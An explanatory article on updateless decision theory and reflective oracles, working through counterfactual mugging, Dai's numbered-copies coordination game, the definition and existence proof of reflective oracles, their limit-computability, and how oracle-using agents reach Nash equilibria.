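# Reflective oracles and when an agent's belief about its own policy makes it nearly optimal by updateless standards

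## What is an updateless decision procedure, and why do its beliefs about itself matter?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or program that receives observations and acts on them, should choose when it does not know everything about the world. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be before any observations come in. It also has a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails is worth $5 before a fair coin is flipped. A conditional expectation is the same average taken only over the cases in which some statement holds, so the bet is worth $10 given heads.

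In most decision theories, an agent updates its probabilities on what it observes and then picks the action that looks best. An updateless agent instead picks the policy that looks best under its prior, and follows that policy whatever it observes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability distribution over actions) to every observation the agent might receive. The prior value of a policy π, written V(π), is the expected utility of having that policy, judged before any observation.

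The idea took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, and later entered the research literature. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) count policy selection as one of two recent insights into decision theory. The other is the problem of logical counterfactuals, which is how to say what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output than it does.

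### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and perfectly reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

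Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. Both calculations use the same amounts and preferences, but the second leaves out the heads branch because the agent now knows that heads did not happen. An agent that updates on tails therefore refuses, while an updateless agent pays because it still uses the first calculation.

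The agent would commit in advance to an act that it rejects when the time comes, a conflict that economists and philosophers call dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) attributes the inconsistency to both leading theories. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory rates it by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. An agent following either theory refuses to pay Omega on tails, although it would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. The entry adds that even under these theories, an agent has a reason to pay if it thinks it might be the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

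Whether paying is rational is still disputed, and Nesov himself ended by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning. The case against paying is intuitive, since the agent loses $100 and gets nothing back. One argument for paying comes from a symmetrical version, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and an agent that refuses gets nothing either way. This game differs from Nesov's, but it shows that an agent can be certain to gain by taking into account the branch that did not happen.

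The policy an updateless agent chooses also depends heavily on its prior. In a reply to Nesov's post, a reader imagined a second being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets this being with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy only when p is below about 0.33. Because an updateless agent follows whichever policy has the highest expected value under its prior, a strange prior will lead it to strange policies.

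An updateless agent still uses what it sees, since its policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Wei Dai, who worked out the original procedure, gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent must state the probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The policy with the best average score over all orders of drawing is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is ½ at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An ordinary Bayesian would state the same probabilities. The two kinds of agent act differently only when an action at one observation affects what happens in cases that the observation has ruled out.

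### Two versions of the procedure

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described the agent as a program that knows its own source code and receives an input, namely everything it has ever observed. The world is a further program, or a collection of possible ones, and some of these call the agent's program as a subroutine. On receiving its input, the agent considers each output it might return and works out how the world programs would run if it returned that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes. People now call this version UDT 1.0. In the notation used from here on, its choice at observation o is

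UDT 1.0: the action a that maximises E[U | π(o) = a].

U is utility, E is the expectation under the prior, and the bar means "given that". The condition π(o) = a means that the agent's policy assigns action a to observation o, whether or not o occurs. Evidential decision theory differs only in that it also conditions on o having occurred.

In the mugging, the formula compares E[U | π(tails) = pay] with E[U | π(tails) = refuse]. If the agent trusts Omega's prediction, the expected value is $4,950 for paying and nothing for refusing. Dai pointed out that this answer depends on the agent believing that choosing to pay makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. With these stakes, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough, because paying costs ½ × $100 in expectation and brings in ½ × $10,000 times the increase in probability.

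The improved version, UDT 1.1, which Dai published in February 2010, searches over whole policies:

UDT 1.1: find the policy π* that maximises V(π), then at observation o do π*(o).

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes both UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Each needs what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a function M that gives probabilities for the ways the world programs might run. In UDT 1.0, M takes an input, an output and a possible course of events, and returns the probability of those events if the agent gives that output on that input. In UDT 1.1, M takes a complete input–output mapping instead of the single pair. The mapping specifies what the agent does on every input, whereas in UDT 1.0 M has to fill in what the agent does on all the other inputs.

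In counterfactual mugging the gap does no harm, because only one observation calls for a decision. Dai found a game in which it does.

### The game of the numbered copies

Omega tells the agent that it has just copied the agent. The two copies are numbered 1 and 2, and each learns its own number. Each must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

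People find the game easy, and most would settle on something like "1 takes A, 2 takes B". Dai asked whether UDT 1.0 finds such an answer by its own rule. The copy with number 1 considers what its choosing A would imply about the same program's output on input 2. If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it instead implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses A. Both options then win, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and may as well take A. The copy with number 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get nothing.

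UDT 1.1 compares four policies: AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is the choice at 1 and the second is the choice at 2. AB and BA earn the two copies $20 in total, while AA and BB earn them nothing. The procedure has to break the tie between AB and BA, and any fixed rule will do, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Both copies run the same search with the same rule, so both arrive at AB, and number 1 plays A while number 2 plays B.

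A short calculation, which goes a little beyond Dai's argument, shows that UDT 1.0 has a reason to choose between A and B only if its prior already treats them differently. Let x be the probability that number 2 plays A given that number 1 plays A, and let y be the probability that number 2 plays A given that number 1 plays B. For number 1, choosing A is worth $20 × (1 − x) and choosing B is worth $20 × y, so it prefers A when x + y is less than 1 and B when x + y is more than 1. If the prior treats A and B alike, so that swapping the names everywhere changes no probability, then y must equal 1 − x. The sum is then exactly 1, and UDT 1.0 is indifferent. Dai's two cases are the extremes x = 1 and x = 0, but the indifference holds for every value in between.

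Such a prior can help or hurt. If the agent regards its outputs at the two numbers as independent, each copy plays against whatever it thinks the other is more likely to do.

| Believed probability of A at 1 | Believed probability of A at 2 | Choice at 1 | Choice at 2 | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | A | B | $20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | B | A | $20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | B | B | $0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | A | A | $0 |

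The procedure and the game are the same in every row. Only the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour change, and they determine whether it wins everything or nothing. UDT 1.0 has no determinate answer here because its definition does not specify those beliefs. In McAllister's terms, it is easy to write down a function M with which UDT 1.0 plays the game perfectly. Under one such M, number 1 believes that the other copy plays B, and number 2 believes that the other copy plays A. But whoever writes down that M has already solved the coordination problem and built the solution into M.

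The pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2018), in a discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, denied that the tie between AB and BA causes the problem and proposed a variant in which both copies prefer the same winning arrangement. Suppose AB pays $20 in total and BA pays $12. An agent that thinks it plays A with probability 0.2 at either number, independently, will still play A at both and win nothing. For number 1, A is worth $20 × 0.8 = $16 against $12 × 0.2 = $2.40 for B. For number 2, A is worth $12 × 0.8 = $9.60 against $20 × 0.2 = $4 for B.

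The same discussion included a disagreement about what UDT 1.0 is. cousin_it prefers a version that acts only on theorems it can prove, of the form "if every instance of me that sees this observation takes this action, the utility is a certain amount". When the utility also depends on an instance that sees something else, there is usually no such theorem. In his example, an experimenter tells each of two players, in separate rooms, which button to press. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does and nothing if neither does. The proof-seeking agent has no theorem to act on, because it cannot prove what the other player will do when given a different instruction. An agent that works with probabilities can choose to obey, since obeying yields at least $100 whatever the other player does and disobeying yields at most $100.

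So how accurate an agent's beliefs about itself need to be depends on the game. If one action is at least as good as the others whatever the agent does elsewhere, almost any belief about itself will do. But in the numbered-copies game, changing the action at one observation reverses which action is best at the other. The other party to the discussion granted that UDT 1.0, run on probabilities, may well coordinate in many games. He objected that it would do so through assumed correlations, and that nobody had proposed a mechanism that would reliably produce the right ones. His objection seems correct, and it applies fully to the numbered-copies game.

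### Why an agent cannot simply predict itself

The agent could fix this by working out what it does under the other number, but simply running its own program on that number would never finish. The run on input 1 would start a run on input 2, which would start another run on input 1, and so on.

A better predictor might analyse a program without running it. A diagonal argument, like Alan Turing's for the halting problem, shows that no such predictor can be right about every program. Suppose that a program P always finishes and, given the code of any program that outputs A or B, correctly predicts the output. Let D be a program that contains a copy of P and has access to its own code, which a standard construction makes possible. D runs P on this code, then outputs B if P predicts A, and A if P predicts B. P is wrong about D in both cases, so no such P exists.

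Ordinary self-interest can produce D, even though D looks contrived. If an agent can consult P and is offered $10 for making whichever choice P does not predict, it becomes D simply by maximising utility. The table above contains a milder case. In the third row, the agent plays B at both numbers because it expects to play A at both. In the fourth row, it expects B and plays A, so in both rows the agent's belief causes behaviour that makes the belief false.

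The argument rules out a deterministic predictor that is always correct about programs that can consult it, including an agent reasoning about itself. Many programs are still predictable, such as any program that prints A and stops.

If the predictor can answer with probabilities, a consistent belief exists, but only if the agent's choice is random when it is indifferent. Suppose P now announces a probability p that the agent chooses A, and the agent again wins $10 for the choice to which P gives the lower probability. If p is below ½, the agent chooses A for certain, so the correct forecast was 1. If p is above ½, it chooses B for certain, so the correct forecast was 0. At p = ½ the agent is indifferent, and the forecast is correct only if it chooses A half the time. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as "take A", would make the forecast wrong. Reflective oracles supply the randomness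 needed at this point. They are idealised devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

Dai called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumed a subroutine that forms the needed beliefs. LessWrong's entry describes the same problem as central to the theory. A UDT agent has to work out its own actions, but it needs probabilities for those actions to do so.

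Always using UDT 1.1 would avoid much of this, since it never has to guess what it does at other observations, but it has to search over whole policies. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are 2²⁰ policies, more than a million, while UDT 1.0 compares just two actions at any one observation. If the observations are strings of ten binary digits, there are 1,024 of them, and the number of policies has 309 digits. An agent that could choose one action at a time and still do about as well would be far easier to build and to reason about.

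A game from the same entry suggests how an agent's beliefs about itself might lead UDT 1.0 to choose as UDT 1.1 does. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.1 takes $20, but UDT 1.0 may take $10, depending on its prior. If UDT 1.0 treats its two choices as independent and gives probability s to taking $20 on the other side, then $20 is worth 20s and $10 is worth 10(1 − s), so it takes $20 only when s exceeds one third. An agent convinced that it behaves as UDT 1.1 would has an s close to 1, so it takes $20 without searching through policies.

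Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent has consistent beliefs about its own output, and its prior gives probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, to its policy being the one UDT 1.1 would choose. Does the agent do nearly as well as UDT 1.1 in every game, or only in some?

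## How does a reflective oracle answer questions about programs that use it?

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can call in a single step to get answers it may be unable to compute itself. The standard example is a halting oracle, which takes the code of any ordinary program and returns whether that program ever stops. A halting oracle only covers programs that do not call it, so an agent that calls it cannot use it to predict itself. A reflective oracle also covers programs that call it, but it has to answer some questions at random.

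*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gave the definition that later work builds on. According to *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), the idea began when Fallenstein tried to let agents predict each other using a truth predicate in logic, and Christiano then suggested using Turing machines instead. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program with unlimited memory.

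### The definition

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine with two extra instructions. One flips a coin that lands heads with any chosen rational probability. The other calls the oracle O, which returns 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. Roughly, the pair represents the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself call O.

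The oracle's answers can be random, and separate calls are independent even when they repeat the same query. The oracle is therefore completely described by an infinite table that lists, for each query, its probability of answering 1. If the oracle is deterministic, every entry is 0 or 1.

An oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query (M, p):

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1 for certain;
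- if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 for certain.

When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer with any probability. Suppose M always stops and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle must answer 1 to the query (M, 0.6), because 0.7 is above 0.6. It must answer 0 to (M, 0.8), because M outputs 0 with probability 0.3, which is above 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. It may give either answer only when p is exactly 0.7.

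The probabilities in these conditions are the ones M has when it runs with O itself. The table affects how programs behave, which in turn restricts what the table may contain. So the definition states a consistency requirement but gives no method for filling in the table.

### The liar program

The previous section described a program that consults a predictor about itself and then does the opposite of the prediction. With a reflective oracle O, this becomes a program L that calls O on the query (L, ½) and outputs 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1.

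Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (L, ½). L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 with probability a. If a < ½, L outputs 1 with probability above ½, so the first condition requires a = 1, a contradiction. If a > ½, L outputs 0 with probability above ½, so the second condition requires a = 0, also a contradiction. Therefore a = ½. L then outputs each digit with probability ½, so neither condition applies and the oracle can answer 1 with probability ½.

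Fallenstein and colleagues gave ½ as an answer that works. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) added that every reflective oracle must give this answer.

The same reasoning works at other thresholds, but the oracle's answer is then no longer an even coin flip. Suppose L calls O on (L, p) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If 1 − a were above p, the first condition would require a = 1, and L would never output 1. If 1 − a were below p, the second would require a = 0, and L would always output 1. Each case contradicts its assumption, so a must equal 1 − p. At p = 0.9, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.1, and L outputs 1 with probability 0.9. Only this probability makes the oracle's answers consistent with L's behaviour, so the randomness does not express ignorance about L.

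Fallenstein and colleagues build agents that ask the oracle to compare two actions and use its answer as their choice. When the actions tie, the oracle can answer randomly, so the agent acts randomly, as the agent in the earlier $10 prediction game needed to do.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to satisfy the conditions for infinitely many programs at once, not just the liar, and many of these programs query the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible. The liar is a one-dimensional example of the idea.

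Start with any guess a for the oracle's probability of answering 1 to (L, ½). Work out how L would behave under that guess, and then write down the set F(a) of answers that the conditions would permit given that behaviour:

- F(a) contains only 1 if a is below ½;
- F(a) contains only 0 if a is above ½;
- F(a) is the whole interval from 0 to 1 if a is exactly ½.

A fixed point is a guess that lies in its own set of permitted answers. Plotted against a, F is a horizontal line at height 1, then a vertical drop at a = ½, then a horizontal line at height 0. Fixed points are where this graph meets the diagonal, which happens halfway down the drop. If the oracle had to answer deterministically at a tie, only the two end points of the drop would remain. The diagonal would pass between them, so there would be no fixed point.

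Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says when such a meeting point must exist. Suppose F assigns to every point of a set K some subset of K. The theorem guarantees a point x that lies in F(x) under the following conditions:

- K is non-empty, compact (in finitely many dimensions, closed and bounded) and convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points;
- every F(x) is non-empty and convex;
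- F has a closed graph, which means that if points xₙ approach x, points yₙ approach y, and each yₙ lies in F(xₙ), then y lies in F(x).

To apply the theorem, Fallenstein and colleagues take each point of K to be a pair of tables whose entries are numbers between 0 and 1. The table *query* gives, for every (M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. The table *eval* gives, for every machine M, a proposed probability that M outputs 1. K is convex because the entry-by-entry average of two such pairs is another such pair. It is also compact if convergence means that each entry converges separately. K has infinitely many dimensions because there are infinitely many machines, so the proof needs Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem.

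The map F takes a pair (*query*, *eval*) to the set of new pairs (*query′*, *eval′*) that are consistent with it. For the oracle's answers, *query′*(M, p) must be 1 if *eval*(M) is above p and 0 if *eval*(M) is below p. If *eval*(M) equals p, *query′*(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

For the machines, *eval′*(M) depends only on the first step of M's computation. The proof counts the contents of a machine's memory as part of the machine, so that whatever M has become after one step is just another machine N with its own entry in the table. The rules are then:

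- if M takes an ordinary step to N, *eval′*(M) = *eval*(N);
- if M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, *eval′*(M) = r × *eval*(N) + (1 − r) × *eval*(N′);
- if M calls the oracle, the same average applies, with the entry in *query* as the probability of the answer 1;
- if M stops, *eval′*(M) is 1 if it has output 1, 0 if it has output 0, and any number from 0 to 1 if it has output something else.

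F meets the conditions of the theorem. Each entry of the new pair is either fixed or can be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other entries, so the set of permitted pairs is non-empty and convex. To check that the graph is closed, suppose a sequence of *eval* tables converges to one in which *eval*(M) is above p. From some point on, every table also has *eval*(M) above p, so every permitted *query′*(M, p) is 1, and their limit is also 1. The case below p is symmetrical. If *eval*(M) equals p in the limiting table, any value of *query′*(M, p) from 0 to 1 is permitted, so the limit is permitted too. The remaining rules are equations that still hold in the limit.

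There is therefore a pair of tables that lies in its own permitted set. In this pair, *eval* obeys the step rules with respect to itself. Following the rules through the first t steps of a run shows that *eval*(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. Letting t grow gives

P(M outputs 1) ≤ *eval*(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

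If M outputs 1 with probability above p, then *eval*(M) is above p, and the oracle answers 1. If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, then *eval*(M) is below p, and the oracle answers 0. These are the two conditions in the definition, so the table *query* is a reflective oracle.

The proof needs randomisation in two places. First, K would not be convex without fractional entries, since the average of a table that answers 0 and a table that answers 1 is a table that answers 1 half the time. Second, the oracle must be allowed to use any probability at a tie, because the permitted set would have a gap if it contained only 0 and 1. A fixed rule such as "answer 1 at ties" would remove the gap but break the closed graph, because values of *eval*(M) just below p would permit only the answer 0, while their limit p would permit only the answer 1. Under either restriction no reflective oracle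 could exist, since the liar would have no consistent answer.

For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that also provides a way to find the answers. Suppose there are n queries, and each machine in them calls the oracle at most B times, only on those same queries. Then there is a game with n × (2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium supplies a set of consistent answers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Each query (M, p) has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 serves as the oracle's probability of answering 1. Choosing 0 earns this player p, and choosing 1 earns it, on average, the probability that M outputs 1. The player therefore chooses 1 when that probability is above p and 0 when it is below, as the definition requires.

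The game needs the other players because a machine may call the oracle repeatedly and must get an independent answer each time. Each main player has B copies, which supply the extra answers, and each copy has an opponent. The copy wins by matching its opponent's choice. The opponent wins by choosing 0 when the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0, or by choosing 1 when the copy chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the opponent would do best to always choose 0, and the copy would then switch to 0 to match it. The game is stable only when the copy chooses 1 with the same probability as the main player. For the liar, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players.

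### From yes-or-no answers to probabilities

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities, but the oracle returns only 0 or 1, so the agent uses binary search to estimate them. Suppose M always stops and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The query (M, 0.5) returns 0, so the probability lies between 0 and 0.5. The query (M, 0.25) returns 1, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5. The queries at 0.375 and 0.3125 both return 0, which leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.3125. Each call halves the range, so ten calls determine the probability to within about 0.001.

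If the search queries the exact probability, the oracle may answer randomly, but the search still finds the right value. Suppose that value is ½. If the first query returns 1, the remaining range is ½ to 1, every later query returns 0, and the range closes in on ½ from above. If the first query returns 0, the range closes in on ½ from below. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that the search always converges to the right value.

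The search passes M's code to the oracle and reads the answers. Because it never runs M, an agent can search for the probability of its own actions without starting the endless chain of self-simulation described earlier. However, no finite number of calls can show that a probability is exactly ½ rather than very slightly above it. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this limit helps keep the liar's contradiction from coming back.

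A program can also use the oracle to imitate M without running it, by a procedure given in Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. The program calls the oracle on (M, ½) and flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it moves the threshold to ¼ if the answer was 0 or ¾ if it was 1, and repeats with the new threshold. For the machine above, the successive answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.3. The procedure stops at the first digit with probability ½, at the second with probability ¼, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability ¼ + 1⁄32 + … = 0.3. It takes two coin flips on average.

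The programs so far output a single 0 or 1, but an agent may want to predict a long series of observations. Some early versions of the theory used oracles that answered questions about whole strings of digits. As jessicata recounts, Fallenstein then found that single-bit oracles are enough. This works because the source of the series can be described as a machine that takes the digits produced so far as input and outputs only the next one. A query then has three parts, (M, x, p), where x is the input.

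The probability of a whole string is the product of its digits' conditional probabilities. Suppose the first digit is 1 with probability 0.6, the second is 0 with probability 0.5 given that the first was 1, and the third is 1 with probability 0.9 given that the first two were 1 and 0. The string 101 then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Three binary searches find the three factors to any desired accuracy. Fallenstein and colleagues also reduce choices among more than two actions to single digits, by having the agent compare the first two actions, then the better of these with the third, and so on.

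### Programs that never stop

An agent that considers every program as a possible description of its world will include many that run forever without producing an output, and no general method can identify them all. According to jessicata, the earliest version of the formalism had the oracle answer 0 about any program that never halts, no matter which oracle it uses, but the definition above is more flexible.

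Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The first condition makes the oracle answer 1 whenever p is below 0.3, and the second makes it answer 0 whenever p is above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, neither condition applies.

The definition in Kusum (2026), *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, requires a crossover value q in this gap for every machine and input, so q is at least the probability of output 1 and at most 1 minus the probability of output 0. The oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q, and it may randomise only at q itself. The oracle from the fixed-point proof meets this requirement, with *eval*(M) as q.

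For the machine above, q could be 0.36. A binary search would then find 0.36, just as if M output 1 with probability 0.36 and 0 with probability 0.64. In effect, the oracle splits the 0.2 probability of running forever, adding 0.06 to the probability of output 1 and 0.14 to that of output 0. This is called completing the machine's probabilities. The imitation procedure stops with probability 1 even when M may run forever, and it outputs each digit at least as often as M does.

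Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that lets the oracle randomise anywhere in the gap. Two binary searches about the same machine can then end at different values, so their paper takes the average value as the completed probability. Wyeth and colleagues return to the stricter form, which they call a step reflective oracle, and extend it to machines that output one of several symbols. Each symbol gets its own crossover value, and these values must add up to 1. With two symbols the second value follows from the first, but with three or more, the gaps left by a program that may not stop would allow values that do not form a probability distribution without this requirement. The existence proof needs little change once each machine's entry in *eval* is a probability distribution over the symbols.

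Completion gives an agent usable probabilities for every program, but part of each probability may have no basis in what the program does. In the extreme case of a program that only returns to the same state forever, the step rules require only that *eval*(M) equal *eval*(M), so any crossover value from 0 to 1 is acceptable. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle can even complete two programs with the same actual output probabilities differently.

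### Whether anyone could compute one

No program can compute every entry in a reflective oracle's table, even to within ⅓. If one could, a variant of the liar could calculate its own entry at p = ½ instead of calling the oracle, and output 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. This program is deterministic and always stops, so the oracle's answer must match its output with certainty. If the program outputs 1, the estimate is therefore at least ⅔, which makes the program output 0. If it outputs 0, the estimate is at most ⅓, which makes it output 1. Leike and colleagues prove the result with an argument of this kind. The original liar avoids the contradiction because its output depends on a single random answer from the oracle, while the variant computes the underlying probability and acts on it deterministically.

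Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A function f is limit-computable if an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses for each input x that converges to f(x). The program does not have to indicate how close any guess is. For example, a program can solve the halting problem in this sense by guessing that a given program never stops, running it, and changing the guess if it does stop. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while the given program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the guess is final.

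Their algorithm lists all possible queries in a fixed order and builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it considers tables that cover the first k queries, with entries that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests each table by running the machines in those queries for k steps each and checking whether the results violate either condition. When a machine calls the oracle during the test, the algorithm gives each answer a slightly lower probability than the table states and discards the remaining probability. This keeps the test from overestimating a machine's output probabilities, so a table made by rounding a reflective oracle's probabilities always passes.

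If a table at stage k passes, the algorithm looks for a table at stage k + 1 that also passes and that changes each old entry by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If there is none, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm can return to each stage only finitely often, and the table at each stage eventually stops changing. The limit of these tables is a reflective oracle, because a long enough test would detect any violation.

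Leike and colleagues call this a constructive proof, unlike the fixed-point argument, which uses the axiom of choice and gives no way of finding the oracle. The algorithm is explicit, but their proof that it never runs out of tables starts from a reflective oracle and rounds it off at every stage, so it still depends on the earlier existence theorem. Wyeth and colleagues extend the algorithm to cover step reflective oracles over any finite set of output symbols.

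Limit-computability shows that a reflective oracle need not be much further from computable than the halting problem, but it does not make the oracle practical. Once the algorithm has settled on its final path, the entries at stage k are within 1/2ᵏ of their final values. But no program can determine in general that the algorithm has settled, and backtracking can replace an answer of 0 with an answer of 1. There are also (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ possible tables at stage k, which is about 39 million at stage 5 and more than 10³⁰ at stage 10, although most lie off the algorithm's path. In their talk on Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting sequences, Fallenstein and colleagues said that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to predict one another while uncertain about mathematical facts.

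### Many oracles satisfy the definition

More than one reflective oracle can satisfy the conditions. Such oracles can differ in their answers about programs that never stop, and also about some programs that always stop. Let E be a program that calls the oracle on (E, ½) and outputs the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, then E always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. The same holds for 0. Answering 1 half the time is also consistent, since E then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. No other probability works. For instance, if the oracle answered 1 with a probability between ½ and 1, E would output 1 with probability above ½, and the oracle would then have to answer 1 every time.

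| Program | Query | Consistent probabilities of answering 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the opposite of the answer | itself, p = ½ | ½ |
| Outputs the opposite of the answer | itself, p = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Outputs the answer unchanged | itself, p = ½ | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Never stops | itself, p = ½ | any from 0 to 1 |

Each of the three answers about E belongs to some complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, however one fixes the answers to a set of queries, some oracle gives those answers and satisfies the conditions on all other queries. Wyeth and colleagues infer that if a group of machines calls the oracle only about members of the group, any consistent set of answers about them can be extended to a full reflective oracle. E calls the oracle only about itself, so it forms such a group on its own.

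This freedom allows very powerful oracles. For example, some reflective oracle treats a program that runs forever on every input as if it output 1 on input n when the nth ordinary program halts, and 0 when it does not. A single call on input n at p = ½ then determines whether the nth program halts. More generally, Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, so not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. No single oracle makes every distribution computable, because there are more distributions than programs.

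This does not contradict a theorem of Leike and colleagues that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. They prove that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle, and the proof uses a limit-computable one. A program that could decide halting with that oracle could also determine when the algorithm's guesses had stopped changing, and so compute the oracle's table to within ⅓. The deterministic variant of the liar would then produce its contradiction again.

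Results about several agents that predict one another usually assume that the agents all call the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents, but sensible for one agent that uses a single oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. Even then, an agent that acts as it expects itself to act is in the same position as E. Different oracles can make it certain of different actions, and it takes whichever action it is certain of, even if that action has a much lower prior value than another.

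## Is it enough that an agent's beliefs about itself are consistent?

An agent that merely does whatever it expects to do can be certain that it will take a bad action, and therefore take it. Agents in decision theory usually compare the expected utility of their actions and take the best one. With a reflective oracle, an agent can make this comparison in a single query, even if its world contains other agents that reason about it in the same way. Its beliefs about itself are then consistent and its action is the best one given those beliefs, but in some games it still earns half or less of what it could have.

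### Choosing an action with one query

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent must choose between actions a₁ and a₂. Fallenstein and colleagues use a comparison program, C, that returns 1 with probability

(E[U | a₁] − E[U | a₂] + 1) / 2.

This probability is above ½ if a₁ is better, below ½ if a₂ is better, and exactly ½ if they tie. The agent calls the oracle on (C, ½) and takes a₁ if the answer is 1 and a₂ if it is 0. When one action is better, the two conditions in the definition of a reflective oracle guarantee the right answer. When the actions tie, the oracle's answer, and so the agent's choice, can be random.

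For example, suppose a₁ pays $15 and a₂ pays $20, with utility scaled so that $20 is worth 1. C returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below ½, so the oracle outputs 0 and the agent takes the $20.

C runs a model of the world once with each action, which gives utilities u₁ and u₂, and returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₂ + 1)/2. Averaging over the randomness in the world gives the formula above, so C does not have to calculate the two expectations. The agent never runs C, so two agents that reason about each other do not start the endless chain of simulations described earlier. An agent that only makes one oracle call always stops, so a world model can safely contain it.

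The comparison needs a value for each action, including the one the agent does not take. Fallenstein and colleagues compute these values causally, by replacing the agent's output with a₁ or a₂ and leaving everything else in the world model unchanged. UDT 1.0 instead uses the conditional expectation E[U | π(o) = a]. The two methods agree if the choice at o occurs only once and is independent of everything else, and if both actions have positive probability.

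### Consistent beliefs produce a Nash equilibrium

When several such agents share a world, a program F takes all their actions and returns an outcome, to which each agent assigns its own utility. Each agent's comparison program runs F with that agent's action replaced and the other agents' actual outputs left unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities of taking their first action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective conditions on the agents' queries.

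The theorem assumes that:

- F always stops and returns an outcome with a defined utility;
- every agent has a correct model of F and of the other agents' programs;
- all the agents call the same oracle, whose answers are independent from one call to the next;
- an agent that considers changing its own action holds the others' behaviour fixed.

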